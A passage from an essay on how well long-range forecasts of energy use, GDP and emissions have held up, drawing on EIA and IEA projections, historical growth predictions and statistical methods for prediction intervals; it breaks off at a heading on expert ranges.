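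Readers can check the current edition for the same problem. EIA based the economic growth in its April 2026 edition on an S&P model from August 2025. Growth to 2050 is 1.7% a year in the main case and 2.2% in the high-growth case, which only matches the average from 2000 to 2025. Total energy use stays flat or falls slightly in most cases, as it has for 25 years. This corrects the bias of the older editions, but flat energy use is now a core assumption that could become outdated, especially as data centres raise electricity demand.

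### New names for the baseline

In 2026 EIA renamed the Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" without changing how it constructs the run. It did so because people often mistook the Reference case for "EIA's preferred, safest, or most likely case", when its purpose is to show what changes in the other ten cases. EIA had already softened its description of its projections, from what it believed "would happen" under given assumptions in 2022 to what "could happen" in its March 2026 retrospective.

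The new name describes the run more accurately. The baseline includes every rule in force in December 2025, even those the government was trying to abolish. EIA notes in its release slides that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in June 2025 to repeal its greenhouse gas standards for power stations. Those standards are still in the baseline, and a separate case removes them. A utility that didn't know this might take the baseline as EIA's best guess about coal and retire plants too early. The new name could prevent that mistake.

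The case against the change is that a counterfactual can never be wrong. EIA says that governments, companies and trade associations use its projections for planning, and the law requires it to publish "trends and forecasts under various assumptions". EIA reserves the word "forecast" for its monthly outlook, which covers only two years. Anyone who needs a federal view of energy use in 2040 therefore has eleven cases and no statement of which is more likely. EIA also stopped printing its error percentages the year it changed the name. Outsiders can still calculate the errors because EIA released more data, including results for most cases since 2005, but readers no longer get the warning that EIA's own published average error gave them.

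Scorers can largely ignore the label EIA gives its middle case. The method is the same, so the new baseline continues the old series. Scorers can test it as a conditional projection by correcting for the laws, GDP and oil prices that did not turn out as assumed. They can also check whether the outcome fell within the range of cases. In some years it fell outside the range. EIA reports that gas production exceeded even the case with high oil and gas supply, which assumed larger resources and faster technical progress.

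The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich oil-importing countries, dropped the Current Policies Scenario, which assumed no new policies, from its *World Energy Outlook* in 2020. It restored the scenario in 2025, after criticism from the US government and others. Atkinson and Sieminski welcome its return in *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*. Atkinson used to run the IEA's oil division and Sieminski the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), but they write for an advocacy group that opposes much of current climate policy. They argue that without such a baseline, readers took scenarios built on governments' promises as forecasts, and that talk of oil demand peaking by 2030 could discourage investment in supplies the world will need.

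That is a reasonable argument for publishing the scenario, but Atkinson and Sieminski also treat it as the more realistic path, which repeats the misreading they complain about. The IEA says the scenario is not strictly business as usual. EIA's record is also a reason for caution, since its projections assumed unchanged laws too and overestimated oil consumption in 73% of comparisons and coal consumption in 80%. Governments were mostly tightening their energy policies in those years. Some are now loosening them, so the next errors could go the other way.

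The IEA now has two main scenarios that start from present conditions. In the restored one, world energy use rises by 32% between 2024 and 2050. In the other, which also counts policies announced but not yet adopted, it rises by 19%. The first total for 2050 is about 11% higher than the second, a gap no larger than EIA's average error for the United States after ten years. If the IEA does not say which scenario it expects, it can later point to whichever came closer. Anyone scoring these projections should therefore choose one scenario now, or report scores for both.

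## Judging forecasts of GDP and industrial growth

A poor GDP forecast can spoil a forecast of energy use, as the EIA's record shows. Forecasts of food, minerals and emissions depend on GDP in the same way. The most common mistake in forecasting GDP is to assume that a country's recent growth will continue. This assumption works tolerably well for countries already growing near the long-run average, such as the two Keynes had most in mind, but very badly for fast-growing ones.

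Most tests of growth forecasts cover horizons of only one or two years, and few cover even ten. Evidence on longer horizons comes mainly from individual forecasts, and people tend to remember the bad ones.

### Soviet output in American textbooks

Paul Samuelson wrote in the 1961 edition of his best-selling American textbook, *Economics*, that Soviet national output was about half the American level and growing faster. His figures implied that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States between 1984 and 1997, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). The Soviet Union would have had to grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than the United States to catch up by 1984, or 1.9 points faster to catch up by 1997.

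Conversable Economist's *China Worries* (2018) notes that Samuelson expressed some scepticism about Soviet statistics. His two dates are also closer to a pair of scenarios than to a firm prediction, but in both, Soviet output gains a great deal on American output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Soviet output was about 41% of American output in 1960 and 36% in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union broke up. Samuelson's slower path would have raised the ratio by 72% over those years, to about twice Maddison's figure for 1989. A forecast of no change would have been 15% too high.

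The later editions are harder to excuse. By 1980 the overtaking dates had moved to between 2002 and 2012. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that textbooks between 1960 and 1980 reported faster Soviet growth while keeping the ratio of Soviet to American output constant. These claims contradict each other, since a country that grows faster for twenty years must gain ground. If the ratio was still about half in 1980, the new dates imply a growth advantage of 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points a year, slightly more than in 1961, despite two decades without any catching up. Campbell McConnell's rival textbook contained the same contradiction. In 1963 it put Soviet output at half the American level and growing two to three times as fast, and in 1990 it still put Soviet output at half.

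Some contrary evidence was available early. Time magazine reported a CIA analysis that put Soviet growth below 2.5% a year in 1962 and 1963, against 5.5% in the United States. Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, but forecasters should have widened their range in response.

Even the starting ratio of Soviet to American output was uncertain, because it depended on which country's prices were used. The CIA's *Rubles Versus Dollars* explains that a country's output always looks larger, relative to another's, when valued at the other country's prices, so Soviet output was a larger share of American output in dollars than in roubles. A country growing 2.9 percentage points faster than its rival catches up in 24 years if it starts at 50% of the rival's output, and in 32 years if it starts at 40%.

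Levy and Peart blame the theory more than politics. Samuelson and McConnell reasoned from a simple model in which every economy uses its resources efficiently and only chooses between consumption and investment. Because the Soviet Union invested more, the model implied that it would grow faster. Two textbooks by authors further to the left, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, described Soviet institutions in more detail and avoided the mistake. Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?* questions whether ideology mattered so little, and suggests that a sample including strongly right-wing economists would show a larger effect. That is possible, but the comparison covers too few textbooks to settle it.

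The theory did not really support the forecast anyway. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* discusses a defence by the economist Brad DeLong, who derives the optimism from the production function described earlier. Soviet productivity was lower than American, the argument goes, but the gap had no strong tendency to change, so heavy investment would carry Soviet output upward. In that model, however, a higher investment rate speeds up growth only for a time. Output per worker eventually settles at a level proportional to

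s^(α/(1−α))

where s is the share of output invested. With α at one third, the exponent is one half, so doubling the investment share raises output per worker by 41% in the long run. A country at half the American level would rise to about 71% and stay there. To draw level, it would have to quadruple its investment share or become more productive.

### Herman Kahn on Japan

Herman Kahn, whose *The Year 2000* had extended postwar trends to the end of the century, published *The Emerging Japanese Superstate* in 1970. According to Aliber (2011), Kahn predicted that Japanese GDP would double by 1975, double again by 1980, and grow by an average of 9% a year up to 2000, reaching nearly 16 times its 1970 level. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since growth of 9% a year for 30 years would multiply GDP by about 13. Doubling in five years would require growth of about 15% a year, compared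 with roughly 10% in the 1960s.

| Japanese output (1970 = 1) | Kahn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4 | about 1.5 |
| 2000, at 9% a year | 13 | about 2.7 |

Kahn's forecast for 2000 was almost five times too high because it overestimated annual growth by more than five percentage points. Most of the error arose early, when growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. By 1980 the economy was already well under half the size he had predicted.

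Yet the forecast looked good for a while. Kahn had also written that Japan might well become the leading economic power late in the century or early in the next, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Japan foreseen as No. 1 Power* reported at the time. In 1988 Japanese income per head passed the American figure at market exchange rates, largely because the yen had almost doubled against the dollar in three years. The comparison was therefore a poor guide to how much Japan produced. At market exchange rates, Japan's economy was about half the size of the American one in 2000 and about a seventh in 2025.

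### The United Nations study of 1977

Leontief's team built its model for the United Nations to work out what faster growth in poor countries would require, rather than to extend past growth. *The Stubborn Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, in Resources, gives the two aims as testing how resources and pollution would affect the UN's development strategy, and building a model that planners could keep using. *The future of the world economy* (Leontief, Carter and colleagues, 1977) presents several alternative projections up to 2000.

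The method is input-output analysis. Each industry buys from the others in fixed proportions, so a target for final goods determines how much every industry has to produce:

x = (I − A)⁻¹ × d

Here d lists the final goods wanted from each industry, A lists what each industry buys from the others per unit of its own output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total output each industry needs. Suppose a dollar of machinery takes 20 cents of steel and a dollar of steel takes 10 cents of machinery. Delivering $100 of machinery to final buyers then requires about $102 of machinery and $20.40 of steel. The calculation is good at finding bottlenecks, but the forecaster has to supply d and an A that describes the technology of 2000.

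One run assumed that output would grow 6% a year in developing countries, the UN's target, and about 4.5% in developed countries. Because population grew faster in developing countries, the gap in income per head stayed at its 1970 level of about 12 to 1. In another run, the team set growth at roughly 6.9% for developing countries and 3.6% for developed ones to narrow the gap to about 7 to 1 by 2000.

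The second run is a target, so missing it reflects more on governments than on the model. The first can be scored as a projection of existing aims and trends. By a rough calculation from Maddison's figures, output between 1970 and 2000 grew by 4% to 5% a year in the developing regions and about 2.5% in the developed ones, including the Soviet bloc. The gap narrowed slightly, to perhaps 10 to 1, with much of the change due to China. The projected ratio was therefore only about 20% too high, but projected output was over 70% too high for the developed regions and around 50% too high for the developing ones. The study was a fairly good guide to inequality between countries, but anyone who used it to plan mines or power stations would have built far too many.

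### How weakly past growth predicts future growth

Errors like Kahn's follow from the general tendency of growth rates to regress to the mean. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers compared each country's growth in output per head in each decade with its growth in later decades.

| Earlier period | Later period | Correlation | Variation explained | Countries |
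|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 1970–80 | 0.34 | 12% | 108 |
| 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 0.34 | 11% | 142 |
| 1980–90 | 1990–2000 | 0.36 | 13% | 142 |
| 1990–2000 | 2000–10 | 0.24 | 6% | 142 |
| 1970–80 | 2000–10 | −0.02 | 0% | 142 |
| 1950–70 | 1990–2010 | 0.05 | 0% | 70 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight-line formula could predict a country's later growth exactly from its past growth, and a correlation of 0 would mean that past growth was no help in such a prediction. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in later growth between countries that earlier growth explains. This share is at most 13% for neighbouring decades and practically zero after a gap of twenty years.

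This tendency to move back towards the average is called regression to the mean, and it suggests a simple forecasting rule:

forecast = m + b × (g − m)

where g is the country's recent growth, m is the world average and b is the share of the difference that lasts. Extrapolation sets b at 1. Pritchett and Summers estimate about 0.3 for the next decade and 0.2 or less for later ones. Japanese output per head grew by 9% a year from 1959 to 1970. With a world average of 2%, the rule gives 2 + 0.3 × 7, or 4.1%. In the episode that followed, growth was 3.4%. The test is a little flattering, because the estimate of b uses data from after 1970 that Kahn could not have had.

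Very fast growth comes partly from conditions that don't last, such as rebuilding after a war, a single large reform or a run of high export prices. The fastest-growing countries of a decade are those that had most of these conditions at once. Pritchett and Summers also conclude that climate, geography and culture more likely affect how rich a country eventually becomes than how fast it grows. These factors hardly change from one decade to the next, so if they determined growth rates, growth rates would persist too.

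Booms have also tended to end abruptly. In a list of 28 episodes of growth above 6% a year per head, seven were still under way when the data ended. Of the other 21, 19 were followed by slower growth. The median episode lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1%, a fall of about 4.7 percentage points. Part of that fall comes from the method, which identifies breaks in growth after the event and ignores small ones. Growth measured over calendar decades avoids this problem, so it is stronger evidence. But averages can hide very bad outcomes such as Brazil's, where growth per head was 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then almost zero for 22 years.

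The rule also explains one famous success. Pritchett and Summers take Danish output per head before the First World War, extend its growth rate of 1.9% a year to 2010, and come within about 1% of the actual figure. They describe the starting figure as that of 1910 but extend it for only 94 years. Over the full century the forecast would be about 11% too high, which is still excellent. Denmark was growing near the average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave almost the same answer. Denmark was also chosen as an example after it had succeeded. Argentina was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890, and the same method would have been much less accurate there.

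### China and India since 2013

When Pritchett and Summers wrote, most forecasters expected fast growth in China and India to last. The OECD had forecast growth per head of 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India from 2011 to 2030. Pritchett and Summers fed each country's growth and income into equations estimated on all countries. Extrapolating growth, rather than assuming it would regress to the mean, raised the two countries' projected combined GDP in 2033 by $42 trillion, more than twice the size of the American economy at the time.

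Ten of those twenty years can be checked with World Bank data.

| Growth in output per head, 2013–23 | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2000–10 continues | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Growth of 7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Regression to the mean, ten-year equation | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Outcome | about 5.6% | about 4.8% |

The ten-year equation gave the closest forecasts for both China and India. Its skill relative to extrapolation was about 0.85 for China and 0.5 for India. The pandemic made its forecasts more accurate, especially for India, where output fell by about 6% in 2020. But a rule based on past decades already allows for some disasters, because disasters also occurred in those decades.

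Their twenty-year equation has done less well. It forecast growth of 3.9% a year for China and 3.0% for India from 2013 to 2033. China grew by about 5% in both 2024 and 2025, so its growth would have to slow to around 1.5% a year until 2033 for the forecast to come true.

Conventional forecasters did not do badly at shorter range either. Pritchett and Summers criticised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for assuming that differences in growth between countries would persist too strongly, with a coefficient of 0.48 when history suggested about 0.26. The IMF expected Chinese growth per head of 6.5% a year from 2014 to 2018, and it was about 6.4%. Its forecast of 5.1% for India was about a percentage point too low. China slowed gradually, and over five years a forecaster who assumed growth slightly below the current rate beat the statistical rule.

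Two objections to using the rule for China are weaker than they seem. The first is that a huge country should grow more steadily than the small ones that make up most of the sample. But when Pritchett and Summers let persistence vary with size, leaving out China and India, they found that growth was less persistent in large countries. The second is that booms might last longer than slumps. They found some support for this, with an average of 44% of above-average growth carrying over, against 7% of below-average growth. But even the 44% figure gave a forecast of only about 5% growth for China.

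### Tests of expert and official forecasts

Individual cases can be unrepresentative, but Morikawa (2019), in *Uncertainty in Long-Term Macroeconomic Forecasts*, scored a whole group of forecasters, and notes that such tests of ten-year forecasts are scarce. In 2006 and 2007 a Japanese ministry sent a questionnaire to about 3,000 academic economists and 100 forecasters at private institutes, and received 608 responses.

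| Japan, annual average over ten years | Average forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 1.71% | about 0.4% |
| Total factor productivity growth | 1.23% | about 0.7% |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.91% | about 0.3% |

After ten years, the GDP forecast was about 14% too high. The questionnaire showed the economists average growth over the previous ten years, 1.1%, and over the previous twenty, 2.2%. The midpoint of those figures, 1.65%, is close to their average answer, which suggests that the printed figures may have influenced them. Using the ten-year average as the forecast would have roughly halved the error, so the economists' skill against that benchmark is about −0.8. Using the twenty-year average would have produced a larger error than theirs.

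The economists' errors are partly excusable because they had to assume no huge shocks when answering the questionnaire, and the financial crisis followed within two years. Leaving out 2008 and 2009 cuts the average error from 1.3 points to 0.5, but this adjustment favors the economists because it excludes the crash and keeps the 2010 rebound.

Specialists in macroeconomics and growth overestimated growth by about 0.2 points more than other economists did. Academics did somewhat better than forecasters at private institutes and, according to Morikawa (2022), better than the government. The Japanese public may have done better still. Morikawa's *Mid-term Economic Growth Forecasts for the General Public* found that ordinary people's five-year forecasts were much more accurate than those of government, private economists and firms. This need not mean that the public understood the economy better,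 since pessimistic forecasts tend to be more accurate when growth is disappointing.

The same survey asked for 30-year forecasts, which averaged 1.24% a year. These can be scored in the late 2030s, which will be a rare chance to test a large group's forecasts over such a long period.

Official forecasts elsewhere also tend to be too optimistic. Morikawa cites a study by Jeffrey Frankel of budget forecasts in 33 countries, which overestimated growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead, 1.1 points two years ahead and 1.8 points three years ahead. Finance ministries have a motive for optimism, because a higher growth forecast makes a deficit appear to shrink without tax increases or spending cuts. But that motive can't fully explain the bias, since Japanese professors were also too optimistic and had no budget to defend.

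A more general cause of error is assuming an outdated productivity trend. The US Congressional Budget Office, which regularly reviews its own forecasts, found that forecasters in the 1970s kept assuming the trend of the earlier postwar decades after productivity growth had slowed, so they projected too much output. When productivity growth sped up again in the late 1990s, forecasters who had got used to the slower trend were too pessimistic.

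### Growth in climate scenarios

Optimism about growth also affects projections of emissions. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, split emissions into four factors that multiply together:

CO₂ = population × GDP per head × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

They then compared the growth of each factor between 2005 and 2017 with the baseline scenarios behind the IPCC's fifth assessment and with those of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. Emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the IPCC baselines and 73% of the pathway baselines, mainly because GDP per head grew more slowly than projected. Every pathway baseline overestimated its growth in every region, and most of the IPCC baselines overestimated it everywhere except Asia. The population projections were quite accurate.

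Excluding the recession of 2008–09 almost eliminates the error for the rich countries, but not for Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. The scenarios overestimated growth in those regions by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points a year, which adds up to between 13% and 43% over twelve years. Most of that shortfall came in years other than 2008–09, and its causes included the Syrian civil war and Venezuela's collapse.

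A century will contain more such events, so a long-range forecast should allow for them. Burgess and colleagues point out that recessions tend to be larger than booms, so a forecast based on a normal year is biased upward. If an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 4% in the tenth, its average growth is 2.3%. A forecast of 3% a year will be right in most years but 0.7 percentage points too high on average.

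An early miss matters less over a longer horizon. If a scenario overestimated annual growth in output per head from 2005 to 2020, output per head can still reach the projected level by 2040 if it grows faster than projected from 2020 on. The extra growth needed each year is three-quarters of the annual error, because there are 20 years to make up for 15. To catch up by 2100, it is only three-sixteenths. For an error of two percentage points a year, that is 1.5 extra points a year to catch up by 2040 and less than 0.4 to catch up by 2100. Burgess and colleagues therefore think catching up is unlikely by 2040 but possible by 2100.

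Their test covers only twelve years, and the scenarios within each set are far from independent. The pathways took their growth up to 2018 from IMF forecasts, so they all share the same optimistic forecast. IIASA has since updated the figures, which corrects the starting point, but they still project a century without crises.

### Why long-run growth forecasts have become gloomier

Forecasters have become less optimistic about long-run growth. Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara (2019) tracked the average forecasts in Consensus Economics surveys for growth six to ten years ahead, covering 38 economies that produce about 90% of world output. The forecast for the world rose from 3.0% to 3.4% between 1998 and 2007, then fell to 2.5% by 2018. Growth fell short of the forecast made a decade earlier in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. On average, long-range forecasts were too high by 1.2 percentage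 points and three-year forecasts by 0.7.

The decline is puzzling because it came during rapid technical change, as machine learning, cloud computing, robotics and smartphones spread. Kose and colleagues consider three explanations. Forecasters may be projecting forward recent productivity figures that do not capture what new technology contributes. They may be unable to foresee its effects, since changes as large as electricity or the car are rare and take decades to show up in output. Or they may be right, because ageing populations and weak investment outweigh even large gains from technology.

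Their own data suggest a simpler explanation, which is that forecasters assume recent growth will continue, just as Kahn did when growth was faster. Long-run forecasts rise after several years of strong growth and fall after several years of weak growth. They rose before 2007 and fell afterward, much as EIA's oil price assumptions followed the oil price. If this explanation is right, the forecasters' pessimism contains little information about technology.

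That is probably true of productivity but less true of the workforce. Nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2040 has already been born, so a forecast of slower growth in the number of workers rests on more than a trend. Productivity forecasts have no comparable basis. The US Social Security trustees' middle assumption, a little under the average since 1959, is a sensible central guess, but the same approach would have missed every past change of trend.

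Newer studies are still pessimistic. Liu and McKibbin (2025) find general agreement among projections that growth in world output per head will keep slowing, and list as reasons ageing, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. The projections are similar for rich countries but vary considerably for developing regions. Their similarity is weak evidence, because most use the same kind of growth model with a single production sector. Kose and Ohnsorge (2023), in *Falling Long-Term Growth Prospects*, are less fatalistic about some of the causes, and describe trade as a "sputtering but fixable" source of growth.

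Kose and colleagues suspected in 2019 that even the lowered forecasts would turn out too high, but so far they have not. The 2018 forecast of 2.5% covers 2024 to 2028, and in the first two of those years the world economy grew a little under 3% a year at market exchange rates.

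## How wide the range should be

The 2018 forecast that the world economy would grow by 2.5% a year from 2024 to 2028 didn't include a range, or prediction interval, so readers can't tell whether growth of almost 3% is a large miss or an ordinary one.

Lunsford and West use 68% intervals, which for a normal distribution extend about one standard deviation either side of the centre. A planner might prefer 95% intervals, but outcomes fall outside them so rarely that even 150 years of data can hardly test them.

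### Three simple models

Each of these models uses only the past values of a series, such as annual growth, to give an interval for the series' average over the next h years.

In the constant-mean model, each year's growth is a fixed mean plus a disturbance that has nothing to do with the year before. If T years of data have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, the 68% interval is

m ± s × √(1/h + 1/T)

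The term 1/h allows for future good and bad years, which partly cancel out over a long horizon. The term 1/T allows for error in m, which is an estimate. Forecasters easily forget the second term. With 48 years of data, leaving it out makes the interval 19% too narrow for a 25-year forecast and 30% too narrow for a 50-year forecast.

The mean-reverting model, or AR(1), lets good or bad years come in runs. On average, a fraction r of this year's distance from the mean carries over to next year. The forecast for a long period is therefore close to the mean, with a small adjustment for where the series is now. Inflation in Lunsford and West's data typically has an r of 0.62. If it is now 3 points above its mean, the model adds about 0.5 points to the forecast for the next ten years and 0.2 points to the forecast for the next 25. Good and bad years cancel out less when they come in runs than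 when they are scattered, so the interval is wider than in the constant-mean model, by a factor of roughly √((1 + r)/(1 − r)). This factor is 1.3 for GDP growth, which has an r of 0.24, and 2.1 for inflation.

A random walk has no mean to return to. Each year's value is last year's plus a disturbance, so the best forecast is the latest value, x. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of c, the interval is

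x ± c × √((h + 1)(2h + 1)/(6h))

This one widens as the horizon grows. The table applies all three models to a series like the growth of US output per head. That growth had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points a year from 1947 to 2014, according to *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016).

| 68% interval for average annual growth, in percentage points | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
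|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean | ±0.8 | ±0.6 | ±0.4 |
| Mean-reverting | ±1.0 | ±0.7 | ±0.6 |
| Random walk | ±5.8 | ±8.8 | ±12.3 |

A random walk makes the range for growth far too wide, since nobody expects average growth over half a century to be 12 percentage points above or below this year's. It suits series such as interest rates, which can stay far from their old average for decades.

The other two intervals narrow as the horizon lengthens, but the distant future is no easier to forecast, because errors in growth rates compound. In the mean-reverting model, a growth error of ±1.0 percentage points a year over ten years puts the level of output off by about 10%, while an error of ±0.6 points a year over 50 years puts it off by up to a third.

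Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% a year over the next 25 years, with a 68% range of 1.2% to 2.8%. Output would end at 1.64 times today's level in the central case, about 1.35 times at the low end of the range and about 2.0 times at the high end. Growth would still have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside the 68% range. A 90% range would run from about 0.7% to 3.3% a year, or from about 1.2 to 2.3 times today's output.

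### Using only the slow movements

A forecaster choosing among these models has to know whether the series returns to a mean, and how fast. Seventy years of data is often not enough to determine this, so Müller and Watson include that uncertainty in the interval.

They first split the past into an average and a small number of slow waves, and ignore everything faster. With 48 years of data and eight waves, the quickest wave takes 12 years to complete a cycle and the slowest takes 96, so ordinary recessions drop out. They do this because a thirty-year average depends on slow movements, and quick ones are a poor guide to them. This leaves little information. In Müller and Watson's own work, 68 years of quarterly US growth figures shrink to 13 numbers: the average and the sizes of twelve waves.

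The next step is to model persistence with a number d. At 0, disturbances fade quickly, between 0 and 1 they fade slowly, and at 1 the series behaves like a random walk. Negative values mean that slow growth tends to be followed by faster growth. The method calculates a forecast distribution for each of many values of d and averages the distributions, giving more weight to values that fit the slow waves better. For US growth per head, anything from −0.4 to 0.2 fits reasonably well. For US inflation the best value is about 0.65, so its forecast intervals are much wider.

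Müller and Watson use data since 1947 to estimate a 67% range for average annual growth in US output per head of 1.1% to 3.0% over ten years, 1.3% to 2.6% over 25, and 1.5% to 2.4% over 75. They also give a more cautious range, widened until it has the right coverage even for the least favourable kind of persistence. Over 75 years, this range is 0.5% to 2.4%, which lowers the bottom from about three times today's output per head to about one and a half times.

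The choice of data matters as much. With figures going back to 1901, which include the Depression and two world wars, the 25-year range becomes 0.9% to 3.4%, almost twice as wide. Müller and Watson illustrate this with a forecast someone could have made in 1946. Applied to the very volatile data for 1901 to 1946, a simple version of their method gives a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for the next 46 years, anything from almost no growth to more than a fivefold rise. Growth was actually 2.1%. With the volatility of the postwar years, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. They call the wide range implausible today but arguably reasonable in 1946, when many forecasters expected a return to the 1930s and others a boom. That seems right, because nobody in 1946 could have known that the economy would become so much steadier.

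A range can also look right because errors in the method offset each other. Müller and Watson's 80% range for growth per head over 75 years is 1.3% to 2.5%, roughly the same as the range the US Congressional Budget Office had published. But the Office's method ignored the error in the estimated mean, which makes a range too narrow, and the tendency of slow growth to be followed by faster growth, which makes it too wide.

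Because economic data contain so few separate long periods, Müller and Watson tested their method on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average of the next 130. Their 67% intervals contained 71% of outcomes for stock returns. For Treasury bill rates, they contained 53%, or 65% with the cautious version of the method. Intervals that assumed a quick return to the mean contained only 11%. These results are weak evidence of how well the method forecasts GDP over fifty years, but they show that a wrong assumption about persistence can make intervals far too narrow.

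### A test on 150 years of data

Lunsford and West have run the most extensive test at long horizons. Their 2021 study covered five variables. A larger version, released in 2024 and published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2026, covers ten variables in 7 to 18 countries each, for a total of 136 series. Most of the series run from the 1870s to 2020.

For GDP growth, they begin with the 48 years from 1871 to 1918. They use only those years to calculate 68% intervals for average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then check whether actual growth fell inside. They move forward one year and repeat until the data run out, which gives 93 forecasts per country at 10 years, 78 at 25 and 53 at 50. They run the whole test twice, once using only the latest 48 years and once using all earlier years. The share of outcomes inside the interval is the coverage rate, which should be 0.68.

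The variables fall into two groups. The stable ones are inflation, stock returns, and growth in GDP per head, labour productivity, money and population. The drifting ones are short- and long-term interest rates, real exchange rates and the share of GDP invested. The table gives the median coverage rate for each group, with the range of the middle half of the rates in brackets.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
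|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable variables** | | | |
| Constant mean | 0.50 (0.39–0.66) | 0.42 (0.27–0.63) | 0.27 (0.13–0.59) |
| Mean-reverting | 0.70 (0.61–0.80) | 0.66 (0.53–0.78) | 0.54 (0.28–0.80) |
| Müller and Watson | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) | 0.67 (0.55–0.77) | 0.58 (0.32–0.81) |
| Random walk | 0.95 (0.90–0.97) | 0.98 (0.95–0.99) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) |
| **Drifting variables** | | | |
| Mean-reverting | 0.55 (0.45–0.65) | 0.40 (0.27–0.58) | 0.31 (0.24–0.50) |
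| Müller and Watson | 0.56 (0.45–0.66) | 0.39 (0.27–0.56) | 0.33 (0.26–0.52) |
| Random walk | 0.70 (0.58–0.77) | 0.72 (0.39–0.84) | 0.78 (0.44–0.89) |

For stable variables, the mean-reverting model and Müller and Watson's method both did well at 10 and 25 years. Even a perfect method would produce coverage rates about as spread out as theirs, because the data contain at most ten separate 10-year periods and four separate 25-year ones. If each period's outcome had a 68% chance of falling inside the interval, about half the coverage rates would lie between 0.58 and 0.78 at 10 years and between 0.52 and 0.84 at 25 years.

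The constant-mean model failed mostly on inflation, money and population, where good and bad years come in long runs. For GDP growth, productivity growth and stock returns, it did about as well as the better models when forecasting ten years ahead.

An interval can achieve a high coverage rate just by being very wide, as the random walk's intervals are for stable variables. Lunsford and West therefore also use a score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses, which is 6.25 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the interval. The mean-reverting intervals are typically 42% wider than the constant-mean ones at ten years and 51% wider at 25, but their scores are nearly equal because smaller penalties for misses offset the extra width. The random walk's scores are three to eight times worse.

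The random walk is the best choice for interest rates and the other drifting variables, though at 25 years its coverage varies widely between series. Assuming that these variables return to a mean gives intervals that are far too narrow.

No model was well calibrated at 50 years. A forecaster who needs a 50-year range could widen the mean-reverting model's range by about 35%, which would raise its coverage from 54% to 68% of outcomes if errors are roughly normal. But the right correction differs between series. Intervals that contained 28% of outcomes should have been 2.8 times as wide, while those that contained 80% should have been about a fifth narrower. The data include only two separate 50-year periods since 1919, so they could hardly have shown that any model was reliable at that distance.

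The results have other limits. The countries are mostly rich ones in Western Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and all have long unbroken records. Growth in poorer countries has been more erratic, so the same methods may need more data or wider ranges to work there. The 17 countries also don't provide 17 independent tests, because the Depression and the Second World War hit nearly all of them at once.

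The forecasts also use revised data that historians and statisticians produced later. Nobody in 1918 had official GDP figures, so a real forecaster would have faced more uncertainty. Lunsford and West think the effect is probably small for averages over long periods.

A more serious concern is how much the results depend on the period. In their 2021 study, Lunsford and West repeated the test with data from 1919 onwards, so the first forecasts were for periods beginning in 1967. Almost three quarters of the coverage rates for GDP growth from Müller and Watson's method were then above 0.78, so the intervals were mostly too wide. This is probably because the method used data from the Depression and the war to forecast calmer decades, but Lunsford and West could not confirm it. Anyone applying the method today has to decide whether the next 25 years could include a shock on that scale. Leaving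 out the worst decades narrows the range, but it means assuming that they will not recur.

### Ranges from past errors

Statistical models of this kind put a range around their own forecast. Someone using an agency's projection can instead base a range on the agency's past errors. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on 18 quantities from the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*. They used the errors in earlier editions to put ranges around the projections in the 2003 to 2014 editions, then compared the ranges with what happened.

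The best general method was also one of the simplest. It uses a normal distribution centred on the EIA's main projection, with the standard deviation of past errors at the same horizon. It ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and first or second for 14. For prices, Kaack and colleagues measure the errors in logarithms. If these errors have a standard deviation of 0.69, about the size of the EIA's typical error in ten-year oil price projections, a projection of $80 a barrel gets a 68% range of $40 to $160.

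Shifting the centre of the range to correct for past bias usually made the forecast worse, because the bias tended not to last. It helped for only two quantities, coal production and household energy use. But a forecaster who leaves the centre alone should still include the past bias when setting the width of the range. The EIA's fifteen-year projections of total energy use had an average error of +19% and a standard deviation of 8%, which gives a range of ±√(19² + 8²), or about ±21%.

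This approach includes errors from every source, including mistaken assumptions about GDP or policy that a model's own statistics would leave out. Its weakness is the shortage of old forecasts. The EIA's record had about 30 editions, and the comparison of methods rests mainly on horizons of two to nine years. Kaack and colleagues also warn that the nature of the errors may change as the EIA revises its model and as technology and regulation change. Almost no agency has enough completed 25-year forecasts to give a reliable range at that horizon.

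### Ranges from experts

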